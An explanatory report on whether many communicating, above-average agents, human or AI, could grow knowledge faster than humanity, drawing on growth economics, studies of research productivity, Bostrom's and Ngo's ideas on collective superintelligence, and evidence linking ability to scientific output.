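# Could a population of communicating, above-average agents expand knowledge faster than humanity does now?

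## The question and its terms

How fast human knowledge grows depends on how many people do research, how able they are and how well they share their results. All three have changed a great deal over the last few centuries. Could a large population of above-average thinkers, human or artificial, expand knowledge faster than humanity does now if they shared their results? Growth economists, scholars who measure science and philosophers who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have each worked on parts of this question.

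The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. He listed ways to loosen the limit without altering anyone's brain: create more people, draw a larger share of the existing population into productive work, and improve the tools and institutions (such as journals and peer review) through which people pool what they know. If he is right about the limit, a bigger or better connected population should discover more. But the essay contains no measurements, and research also depends on things other than thinking.

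### Why the answer matters

The main reason to care about the speed of discovery is what happens when discovery outpaces everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would then come about three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

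People and institutions would not speed up to match faster discovery. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large benefits from faster progress, including longer healthy lives. They also expect people to face hard-to-reverse choices in quick succession, including choices about new weapons and new ways to concentrate power, and some of these could shape the world for a very long time. If no population of agents can speed up discovery by much, institutions will have about as much time to adjust as they have had before.

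Faster discovery does not necessarily improve a society. Bostrom cautions in *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by organism.earth, that a society with greater collective intelligence need not be better off or wiser.

### Agents, communication and knowledge growth

In this report, an agent is anything that can pursue research questions by its own reasoning, whether a person or an AI system. A population is a set of agents that can receive one another's results. Communication includes every channel that carries a result, a method or a record of failure from one agent to another in a form the second can use, such as a journal article, a conversation or a shared data file.

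Knowledge growth is the yearly percentage increase in the shared stock of usable, checked ideas. "Shared" excludes discoveries that are never communicated, and "checked" excludes claims that nobody has tested. A field that holds 1,000 ideas and adds 20 in a year grows by 2 percent. If it still adds 20 a year once it holds 2,000, it grows by 1 percent, even though its researchers are finding things as often as before. People who disagree about whether science is slowing down are sometimes measuring different things, with some counting new ideas per year and others calculating the percentage increase.

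### Two readings of "above-average"

"Above-average" can mean abler than the typical person. Most working scientists already meet that standard, since research careers select for ability and then add years of training. On this reading, the question is mostly what would happen if there were many more such people doing research, or if they were better connected.

"Above-average" can also mean abler than the typical working scientist, which is a much higher bar. No country has ever staffed its whole research system with people of that caliber, because the supply is limited. Software might remove that limit. Bostrom pointed out in a 2009 essay that artificial intellects are easy to copy, and that each copy could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated. Anyone with one system better than most scientists and enough computing hardware could therefore have a population of them.

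The word "average" needs some care in the second reading, because research output is very uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Suppose that 99 researchers produce one unit of work each and the hundredth produces 200. The mean is about three units, and 99 of the 100 fall below it. A population "above the average" in the sense of the mean would then be far stronger than one merely above the typical researcher. The typical researcher is the more useful yardstick, and the one meant here. (Output is also an imperfect guide to ability, since it reflects funding, luck and choice of field.)

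### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The most widely used terms for minds, or groups of minds, that outperform present ones come from Bostrom's 2014 book. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller interacting intellects, and adding more of them or organizing them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot, however long the animals take.

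Bostrom holds that the forms differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. The direct differences matter a good deal for research. A collective does best on tasks that split into parts its members can work on at once. In the summary's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person who runs at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Collectives also have more communication overhead, according to the summary. It tentatively concludes that a comparable speed intelligence could do anything a collective can do, at least as well. One possible exception is the variety of knowledge and approaches that a group brings, though a single fast mind could in principle try different approaches in turn.

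Bostrom illustrates the collective form with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with about a million times Earth's population. If one in every ten billion people is a scientist of Newton's caliber, about 700,000 of them would be alive there, and Bostrom expects new ideas to appear very rapidly. A commenter on the summary objected that Europe produced Newton even though it had under 200 million people in 1700. The commenter thinks science is limited by its capacity to recognize and spread good work, which more geniuses would not fix.

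*Collective superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum that cites Bostrom's book, defines such a system as one whose overall performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom takes "current" to mean the early twenty-first century, and he grants that today's humanity might look close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene. Present-day humanity therefore fails the test, however far it surpasses any single person, because it is one of the systems that a superintelligence must outperform.

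The question about knowledge growth uses this moving baseline but sets a lower bar. A population could discover things somewhat faster than humanity does now without vastly outperforming it, and without being any better at politics or war. Such a population would combine two of Bostrom's forms, collective and quality, because it would have many members and they would be modestly smarter than average. If its members were AI systems, they might have speed as well.

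### Ngo's collective of AI systems

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, applied the collective idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad intellectual competence of a person. He expects that developers who train an AGI will copy it many times to get more work done. If the work involves generating new knowledge, letting the copies share what they learn makes them more efficient. He calls the resulting system a collective AGI.

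Ngo distinguishes a collective AGI from two similar arrangements. One is a single AGI with several internal modules, which its developers train together toward one objective. The other is a network of specialized AI services, each built for its own task. In a collective AGI, every member is generally intelligent and can take on different roles, and members cooperate because it suits them individually. Ngo models this on the human species. He argues that humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of humans accumulated culture, which made the whole group far more capable, not because any one human was clever enough to take over the world.

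Ngo sees a cost and a benefit in this loose structure. Modules trained together fit each other closely, which is why, he says, a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. But a collective can redesign its own rules for debating and sharing information, and people have always found it easier to improve their institutions than their brains. He argues from analogy and offers no experiments.

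AI agents can also be hard to count. One commenter on the essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and suggested a physical test, which is to cut every cable between two sets of computers and see whether both sides go on pursuing goals competently. The number of agents is obvious for people, but for software it depends partly on where the observer draws the boundary. The phrase "a million AI researchers" is usually shorthand for an amount of computation.

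### How fast knowledge grows now

Researchers can't count ideas directly, so they use proxies, the oldest of which is the list of major discoveries. The commenter who objected to MegaEarth reported checking four such lists and finding that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. If so, the total number of recognized advances barely rose as the number of scientists grew. However, the analysis was unpublished, and the commenter had guessed the growth in scientists from the growth in journals. Compilers also pick only the most prominent items of each period, and readers can attend to only so many, so a list can stay the same length while the work behind each entry multiplies. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene, made much the same point about the layers of smaller discoveries behind a modern headline result.

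Publications are easier to count. *Discovery* (2026), from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), puts world output at 2.19 million science and engineering articles in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024. Output grew by an average of 4.9 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles in a little under 15 years. Authors in China and India account for about two-thirds of the increase.

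Some of those articles add nothing. NCSES cites an estimate that the output of paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent articles and sell authorship, doubles every year and a half. It also warns that AI-generated results may distort the counts. According to its *Technical Appendix*, NCSES has removed 5 to 9 percent of indexed articles every year since 2014 because their journals or conferences lacked proper peer review or were suspected of misconduct. Even among honest papers, a count gives a landmark result the same weight as a routine one.

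Milojević, in *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed*, tried to measure the breadth of science instead of its volume by counting the distinct phrases among 10,000 taken from article titles in a given year, about 3,000 articles' worth. More repetition indicates a narrower literature. Between 1900 and 2020 the number of papers grew roughly exponentially while this measure grew only linearly, and since 2004 its growth has slowed and in some years stopped. The breadth of physics, astronomy and biology kept growing, but that of medicine has shrunk since about 2009. These results are a good reason to distrust paper counts, but weaker evidence that knowledge itself has stalled, because a field that concentrates on a fixed set of problems may solve them without coining new phrases. Milojević allows that such concentration could bring faster solutions in the short term.

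Patents record inventions that somebody thought worth protecting. Because inventors often file for the same invention in several countries, the National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) uses "priority patent families", which count each invention once, at its first filing. Patents miss most basic science and cover little of the software that programmers give away. By one estimate the Board cites, that software saved companies $8.8 trillion in development costs for 2020. Patents also vary in importance as much as papers do.

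Total factor productivity (TFP) comes closest to measuring the "usable" part of the definition. Statisticians divide an index of what an economy produces by an index of the labor and capital it uses, so TFP grows when output grows faster than inputs. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output of US private nonfarm businesses rose 2.6 percent in 2025 and combined inputs rose 1.7 percent, for TFP growth of 0.8 percent after rounding. The Bureau treats the latest year as preliminary. Annual TFP growth is noisy. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, it was 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 percent in 2022, 1.6 percent in 2023 and 1.5 percent in 2024. The fall in 2022 does not mean that American firms lost knowledge, because TFP also reflects changes in efficiency, returns to scale and shifts of resources between uses, according to FRED's notes. Longer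 spans are more informative, and the National Science Board's figure of nearly 8 percent for 2017 to 2024 comes to about 1.1 percent a year. These figures cover only one country's economy, and they don't capture knowledge that has no commercial use yet, such as a new theorem.

On the input side, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and their chart uses about 4 percent. Research effort combines the number of researchers with their average productivity, which is close to what "researchers" should mean here, although it is not a headcount.

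The baseline is roughly 4 to 5 percent annual growth in research effort, 5 percent in papers, and 1 percent in US total factor productivity (TFP). Paper counts are a poor test of the question because a population of AI systems could double the number of papers in a year without adding one checked idea. TFP is harder to inflate, though slow to reflect change. Measured by TFP, "faster" could mean very different things. A lasting rise in growth from 1.1 to 1.5 percent a year would clearly count as faster under the question as worded. Fitting a century of growth at 1.1 percent into a decade would require TFP to grow at more than 11 percent a year.

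### What the answer depends on

A simple identity connects these quantities. Research effort is the amount of thinking that a population devotes to research, counted as researchers adjusted for ability and speed. Research productivity is the knowledge growth that each unit of effort yields. By definition, then:

knowledge growth = research productivity × research effort

More agents, or abler ones, increase research effort, but whether knowledge grows faster also depends on research productivity. If effort doubles while productivity halves, because agents repeat one another's work or because the remaining ideas are harder to find, knowledge grows no faster than before. Good communication can raise productivity by sparing agents work that others have already done. A shortage of laboratories or a slow experiment can hold it down however many agents there are. The answer therefore depends on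 how many agents there are, how able they are, how they share what they find, and what research needs besides thought.

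## How the number of researchers affects the rate of discovery

As the number of researchers grows, research productivity can fall because researchers duplicate each other's work or because the remaining problems are harder. These effects have different consequences for a large population of agents, so growth models include a separate term for each.

### The ideas production function

An ideas production function is an equation that relates knowledge growth to research effort and to the knowledge people already have. The simplest version makes growth proportional to effort:

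g = θ · S

Here g is knowledge growth per year, S is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that covers everything else, such as the quality of research institutions. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 1 percent a year, 2,000 produce 2 percent.

To allow for duplicated work, economists raise research effort, S, to a power λ (lambda), so that growth depends on S^λ. If λ is 1, growth is proportional to effort. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort raises growth only tenfold. The mathematics also allows a λ above 1, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they hinder each other.

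The last term allows for difficulty. With A as the stock of knowledge, the full equation is:

g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly growth becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. If β is 1, each doubling of knowledge halves the percentage growth that a given number of researchers can produce, but they still add the same absolute amount every year, such as 20 ideas, however much is already known. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help each researcher add more than before, but percentage growth still falls. If β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too.

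Dividing both sides by S gives research productivity, θ · S^(λ−1) · A^(−β). It can fall because too many people are working at once or because people already know so much, and we can't tell which from the decline alone.

### Permanent and temporary acceleration

Whether more researchers permanently speed up discovery depends on β. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) models an economy in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so a permanent increase in researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Research effort in this model means human capital (education and experience), so a large population alone is not enough. Romer justified a β of 0 by arguing that engineers today are more productive because they can use everything their predecessors worked out. He assumed exact proportionality partly for mathematical convenience, but he also saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities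 were shrinking.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies does not fit the original model, because research effort had grown enormously and growth rates had not. In his modified model, which amounts to setting β above 0, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, not on its size.

If the number of researchers doubles once in this model, the growth rate of knowledge jumps at first. But the faster accumulation makes each further percent harder to find, so growth falls back toward its old rate. The level of knowledge remains higher than it would otherwise have been.

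Knowledge grows at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. If the research workforce S grows at rate n, the growth rate of knowledge g stays constant only when S^λ rises as fast as A^β, so λn = βg and the steady growth rate is λn/β. If n is 4 percent, λ is 1 and β is 3.4 (an estimate for the US economy), this rate is about 1.2 percent a year, close to recent growth in US TFP. If the research workforce in that example stopped growing, knowledge would be growing half as fast after 25 years, whereas in Romer's model it would keep growing at the same rate.

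*Growth* (Jones, 1998), a review of growth models, observes that a change in population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. In a third kind of model, the extra research effort goes into a wider variety of products. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) gives the example of contraceptives. A larger market supports more types, and if each type needs its own researchers, total research can rise without any one product improving faster.

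Whether Romer's or Jones's model is right matters less over a decade than over a century, because the temporary acceleration in Jones's model can last for decades if the number of researchers increases enough.

### Population and technology since prehistory

Human population size is the longest record that bears on the question. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. An invention also takes the same resources to create whether a thousand people use it or a billion. The growth rate of technology should therefore be proportional to population.

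There are no records of technology growth from 5000 BC, so Kremer used population as a stand-in. He assumed that for most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer. If so, the population's growth rate should have risen in proportion to its size, which means the population would have grown much faster than exponentially.

Population estimates fit this prediction quite well. World population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, by 0.073 percent from then until 1600, and by about 2 percent in the 1960s. Over the whole record, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The relationship has weakened in recent decades, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes and smaller families.

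That correlation alone may be weak evidence, and Kremer's second test is more persuasive. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. If more people means more invention, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometer. The Americas came next, with cities, agriculture and 0.36 people per square kilometer, followed by mainland Australia, with 0.026. Tasmania lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the seas rose.

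Chance alone would put the four inhabited regions in that order one time in 24. Four regions is a small sample, they also differed in land quality, and the simple model underpredicts the population of the Americas relative to the Old World. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the pace of technological progress doesn't depend on population size.

Kremer also combined the long record with modern growth rates to estimate both exponents. In the notation used here, his estimates are 1.2 for λ and 0.6 for β, so doubling the population would more than double the rate of discovery at a given level of knowledge. But he counted everyone as a potential inventor. On a steady growth path, we can infer only the ratio of β to λ from the data, and it equals the growth rate of the input divided by the growth rate of knowledge. The number of researchers has grown much faster than the number of people,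 so measuring the input in researchers gives a much higher ratio and makes the same progress look far harder.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured research productivity by dividing growth rates by research effort. Effort was spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Because less able recruits earn less, each adds less to measured effort.

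In the US economy, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) declined somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41. The rise in effort accounts for nearly all of this fall, and slower TFP growth for less than a factor of two. At the average rate of decline, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace.

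An economy-wide figure could mislead if extra researchers were spreading out over more products, as in Young's model, so Bloom and colleagues also studied particular industries and firms. Some of their results follow.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
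| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | rising | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | not estimated |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | not estimated |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

Chips are the best-known case. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 percent a year. That rate held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. The multiple depends on whose spending counts. It is 8 if only the semiconductor share of each firm's research is included, and 347 for Intel alone. The journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), also reports 18.

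Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year, but research aimed at better corn seed rose 23-fold over four decades. Cotton is the exception in the table. When research on pesticides and herbicides is included, cotton research rose only 1.7-fold and its productivity improved slightly.

In medicine, output was measured in years of life saved, and effort by the number of publications or clinical trials on a disease. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Productivity in cancer research had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can apparently get easier before it gets harder. Research productivity for new drugs fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, but it had partly recovered by 2014, when it was down by a factor of 5 from 1970.

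The firm data are broader but cruder, because sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. Among 469 listed firms followed over three decades, the number of researchers needed for a given rate of sales growth rose about ninefold on average, and research productivity rose at only 12 percent of the firms.

The β column is more informative than the rates of decline. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because chip density doubled so many times, yet chips have one of the lowest values of β. A doubling of chip density, with β at 0.2, raises the effort needed for the same growth rate by only about 15 percent, while a doubling of economy-wide TFP, with β at 3.4, raises it more than tenfold. The useful fields for a population that could choose its problems would be those with a low β.

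### Disputes over the measurements

Critics dispute what it means for ideas to get harder to find. An OECD essay describes US corn yields between 1980 and 2008, when agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Because the yearly gain stayed the same as yields rose, annual growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent. Some would call this slowdown proof that ideas are getting harder to find, while others would point out that the same research effort produced the same number of extra bushels.

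Bloom and colleagues largely concede the objection to their wording, and suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Knowledge growth in this report means percentage growth, so their measure is the relevant one. The objection also fails for corn. By their count, research aimed specifically at corn yields rose at least fivefold from 1969 to 2009, so the number of extra bushels per researcher fell too.

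Errors in measuring effort are a more serious worry. If early records miss many researchers, effort will seem to have grown more than it did. Bloom and colleagues guarded against this in the chip data by including forgotten firms such as Fairchild, and Intel accounted for just 0.4 percent of their 1971 total. The economy-wide figures leave out foreign research, and TFP growth also reflects how well an economy allocates its resources. Errors of this kind would have to be very large to cancel a 23-fold rise in effort. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline in research productivity.

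The cause of the decline in research productivity is less clear than the decline itself. The ratio of output growth to research spending must fall whenever growth is steady and spending rises, whatever the cause. Firms may be spending more on "defensive" research that protects their market position without adding much to knowledge, a possibility that Bloom and colleagues mention. They also set λ to 1 in their main estimates, which attributes the whole decline to ideas becoming harder to find and none of it to duplicated research.

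The newest research tries to separate the discovery of ideas from their economic effects. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that US firms' patents per unit of R&D have increased over the last four decades. Firms that patent more still become more productive, and that link has been fairly steady, but the average growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. A 2025 version of the paper, which used 46 years of patent records for all US firms, found little evidence of a general decline even in high-quality patents.

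Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, because firms can file more of them without discovering more. But if Fort and colleagues are right, estimates based on TFP overstate how hard discovery has become. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly concludes that ideas may be harder to sell rather than harder to find. A large population of researchers might therefore expand knowledge more easily than a β above 3 suggests, while doing less for the economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, points out that adding researchers is the obvious remedy only if low gains per researcher are the main constraint.

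### Duplication and simultaneous discovery

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought rival telephone designs to the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Such coincidences happen because researchers work from the same earlier results, so they become able to solve the same problems at about the same time. Adding a third researcher to a problem that two others are about to solve therefore does little to speed up discovery.

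A simple model shows how duplicated work pushes λ below 1. Each researcher picks one of 100 open problems at random, without knowing what the others have picked, and solves it in a year. On average, ten researchers solve between nine and ten different problems, a hundred solve about 63, and a thousand solve practically all 100. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies discoveries by more than six, and the second by only about 1.6.

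So λ need not be fixed. It depends on how many worthwhile problems are open and on whether researchers know what others are doing. In the same example, 100 researchers who divided up the problems would solve all of them. But even with perfect coordination, 1,000 researchers couldn't solve more than 100 problems unless several people could usefully share one.

Simultaneous discoveries do not prove that effort was wasted. Suppose that solving a problem depends only on luck, and that each researcher has a 1 percent chance of solving it each month. Ten people working separately have nearly a 10 percent chance each month, so on average they find the answer in about a tenth of the time. If two of them succeed in the same month, one success is redundant, but having more researchers still shortened the expected wait. A duplicate result can also confirm the first, which matters if only checked ideas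 count as knowledge.

Bloom and colleagues report no consensus on the value of λ, and test their results with 0.75 as an alternative to 1. They also expect duplication to be worse when research expands suddenly than when it expands gradually. That is a problem for any forecast about AI systems, whose numbers could rise very quickly.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75, at which a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up research about thirtyfold. They cite work by Jones and Williams that supports a value above 0.5, and evidence that part of the apparent crowding reflects a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession grows. The estimate of β also depends on λ. For the US economy, β falls from the published 3.1 to 2.4 when λ falls from 1 to 0.75.

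### A century of progress with more researchers

Suppose that research effort has been growing at 4 percent a year for long enough that knowledge also grows at a constant rate. Effort then jumps once by a factor of m and keeps growing at 4 percent a year from its new level. How long does it take to make the progress that would otherwise have taken a century?

The calculation is easier with A^β than with A itself. From the ideas production function, A^β rises each year by βθS^λ, an amount that depends on effort but not on how much people already know. Set A^β to 1 at the moment of the jump. Without the jump, it would grow at a rate of λn and reach e^(100λn) after a century. With the jump, every yearly addition is m^λ times as large, so after t years A^β equals 1 + m^λ · (e^(λnt) − 1). Setting that equal to e^(100λn) and solving for t gives:

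t = ln(1 + (e^(100λn) − 1)/m^λ) / (λn)

The answer depends only on n, m and λ. A higher difficulty exponent β makes further progress harder, but it also means that the ordinary century would have contained less progress, and on the steady path these two effects cancel exactly. This is useful because estimates of β vary so much.

With n at 0.04, the formula gives these times in years:

| Increase in effort (m) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
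|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| 10 times | 46 | 49 | 55 |
| 100 times | 11 | 16 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 | 3.4 | 9 |

Ten times as many researchers would need much more than ten years to make a century of progress, even if they duplicated no work. At 4 percent growth a year, research effort increases almost 55-fold over the ordinary century, so most of the work gets done near the end. The whole century takes about 1,340 times the work that the original researchers do in a year. A workforce that starts ten times as large and grows at the same rate needs 46 years to do that much.

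The acceleration also fades. After a tenfold jump in research effort with λ at 1, knowledge at first grows ten times as fast as before, then about two and a half times as fast after ten years and one and a half times as fast after 25. In the long run, knowledge ends up about 58 years ahead of where it would have been without the jump, whatever the value of λ, because effort growing at 4 percent a year takes 58 years to rise tenfold.

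Duplication matters little when research effort doubles but a great deal when it grows a thousandfold. Fitting a century of progress into ten years would require effort to jump about 110-fold if λ is 1, about 210-fold if it is 0.75 and more than 800-fold if it is 0.5. Such increases are conceivable for AI systems that developers can copy cheaply. The human research workforce could not plausibly grow nearly that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of working researchers at roughly ten million, so a 110-fold increase would require more than a billion.

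The formula also assumes that θ stays constant and that only research effort limits discovery. This second assumption requires new researchers to be fully productive from the start, and equipment, experiments and the checking of results to keep pace with them. If a clinical trial still takes five years, a population a thousand times as large cannot finish that part of the century's work in 1.3 years.

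## How much above-average ability adds

The calculation of how fast a larger workforce could make a century of progress treated researchers as interchangeable. Real researchers differ enormously in ability. Because research effort is adjusted for ability, a population of more capable agents counts as a larger one. The size of this increase depends on the average and spread of ability, and on how steeply discovery rises with ability.

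### Averages and extremes

Scores on intelligence tests roughly follow a normal curve, with most people near the average and fewer and fewer further from it. The standard deviation, which measures the spread, is set at 15 points on IQ tests, so a person two standard deviations above the average (+2) has an IQ of 130. About one person in 44 scores above +2, one in 740 above +3 and one in 31,600 above +4.

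Suppose that everyone gains one standard deviation. Whoever was at +3 is now at +4, so the share of people above the old +4 mark becomes the share that used to be above +3. The curve drops more steeply the further out it goes, so the proportional gains are largest at the extremes. In a population of one million, the numbers are:

| Old mark | Ordinary population | Everyone raised by one standard deviation | Increase | Identical agents at +1 |
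|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above +2 | 22,750 | 158,700 | 7 times | 0 |
| Above +3 | 1,350 | 22,750 | 17 times | 0 |
| Above +4 | 32 | 1,350 | 43 times | 0 |

The last column shows one able agent copied a million times. The copies have the same average as the raised population, but none reaches +2, while the ordinary population has 32 people above +4. Copying an agent at +4 would give a million agents at a level that few people reach.

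If average ability rises by one standard deviation but the spread halves, the share of people more than two old standard deviations above the old average stays the same, and the share more than three above it falls by a factor of 43. So to predict what an above-average population would discover, we need to know how much its members vary. We should also be cautious about the far end of the normal curve, because test designers scale IQ scores to fit that curve and nobody knows whether research ability has the same shape.

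### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of individual chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper there were about 25 with two and one with ten. If nobody publishes more than 100 papers, this rule implies that the most prolific 6 percent of authors write 45 percent of the papers, while the 61 percent who publish only once write 19 percent.

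In 1957, the physicist William Shockley suggested that scientists' output might vary much more than their ability because publishing requires several skills whose effects multiply. A scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognize a worthwhile result, write it up and respond to criticism. If there are eight such steps, someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at each one will be about 25 times as productive. Someone who is only 10 percent better at each will still be about twice as productive, which is encouraging for a population of modestly above-average agents.

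Multiplying many factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a normal curve. To compare the three populations in the table above, we can therefore model an agent's output as e^(kz), where z is ability in standard deviations above the mean and k sets how steeply output rises with ability. An agent of average ability produces 1. The mean output of an ordinary population is e^(k²/2), which is above 1 because the most able members contribute so much. Raising everyone by one standard deviation multiplies that mean by e^k, while identical agents one standard deviation above average produce e^k each.

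| k | Output from the top 1% of an ordinary population | Mean output, ordinary population | Mean output, everyone raised | Mean output, identical agents at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 37% | 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 75% | 90 | 1,800 | 20 |

When k is 2, a population of identical agents at +1 produces no more than an ordinary population of the same size, and when k is 3 it produces much less. So uniformly good agents add the least in fields that depend most on a few exceptional people.

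However, in the model, all inequality in output comes from differences in ability. Scientists who succeed early also get more money, more assistants and better posts, which help them succeed again. Intelligence tests also don't measure several of Shockley's steps, such as persistence in revising a paper.

### Test scores and later discoveries

Separating ability from later advantages requires a measure of ability from before a career begins. One such measure is a contestant's score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, and the average score was 16 out of 42.

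After adjusting for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point went with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Over 11 points, or one standard deviation, this compounds to about a third more publications and nearly 60 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted success better than points on easier ones.

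The gap was much wider for the rarest achievements. Gold medalists who earned a mathematics PhD were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten top-ranked PhD programs to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But only roughly nine contestants, about 0.2 percent, won one, so the exact multiple is not reliable.

These are correlations, and Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that a high score might itself raise a student's confidence or ease entry to a better university. Scores could then predict success even if talent did not matter. Contest problems also differ from research, since contestants know a solution exists and have only a short time to find it without books or colleagues. The mathematician Goro Shimura, quoted in the forum post *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, thought that young people seriously interested in mathematics would lose nothing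 by ignoring the Olympiad. If he is right that contests measure something other than research ability, the true link between ability and discovery may be stronger than the scores suggest.

Opportunity made a large difference among contestants with the same score. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than those from high-income countries, and their work produced 34 percent fewer publications and 56 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule could not isolate the cause, which might be weaker universities, better-paid careers elsewhere or less interest in mathematics for its own sake. They estimate that closing the gap would have raised the whole group's publications by 10 percent and its citations by 17 percent. The estimate leaves out everyone who never reached the contest. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's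 population but produced 64 percent of the gold medalists.

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He and his successors gave the SAT, a test designed for university applicants, to gifted children before they turned 13 and followed them for decades. Camilla Benbow, David Lubinski and their colleagues found that even within the top 1 percent, the highest-scoring quarter went on to earn more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter. This counts against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. It doesn't show that ability caused the whole difference, because high scorers may also have had more encouragement and better schooling.

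Evidence on a broader population comes from Finland, where the army gives its recruits an intelligence test. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) examined the link between these scores and invention. It attributes 66 percent of the variation captured by its model to IQ and 16 percent to parental education, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017). For doctors and lawyers, parental education was the main factor. The effect of IQ on invention held up when the paper compared brothers close in age, so differences between families can't explain all of it.

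The 66 percent is a share of the variation that the model explains, not of all the variation in who becomes an inventor, and Agarwal and Gaule describe the underlying correlation as significant but relatively weak. The share also depends on which other variables the model includes. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), a preliminary draft, attributed 81.7 percent of the explained variation to a person's own education and 16.8 percent to IQ. More able people tend to get more education, so including education in the model makes part of the effect of IQ look like an effect of schooling.

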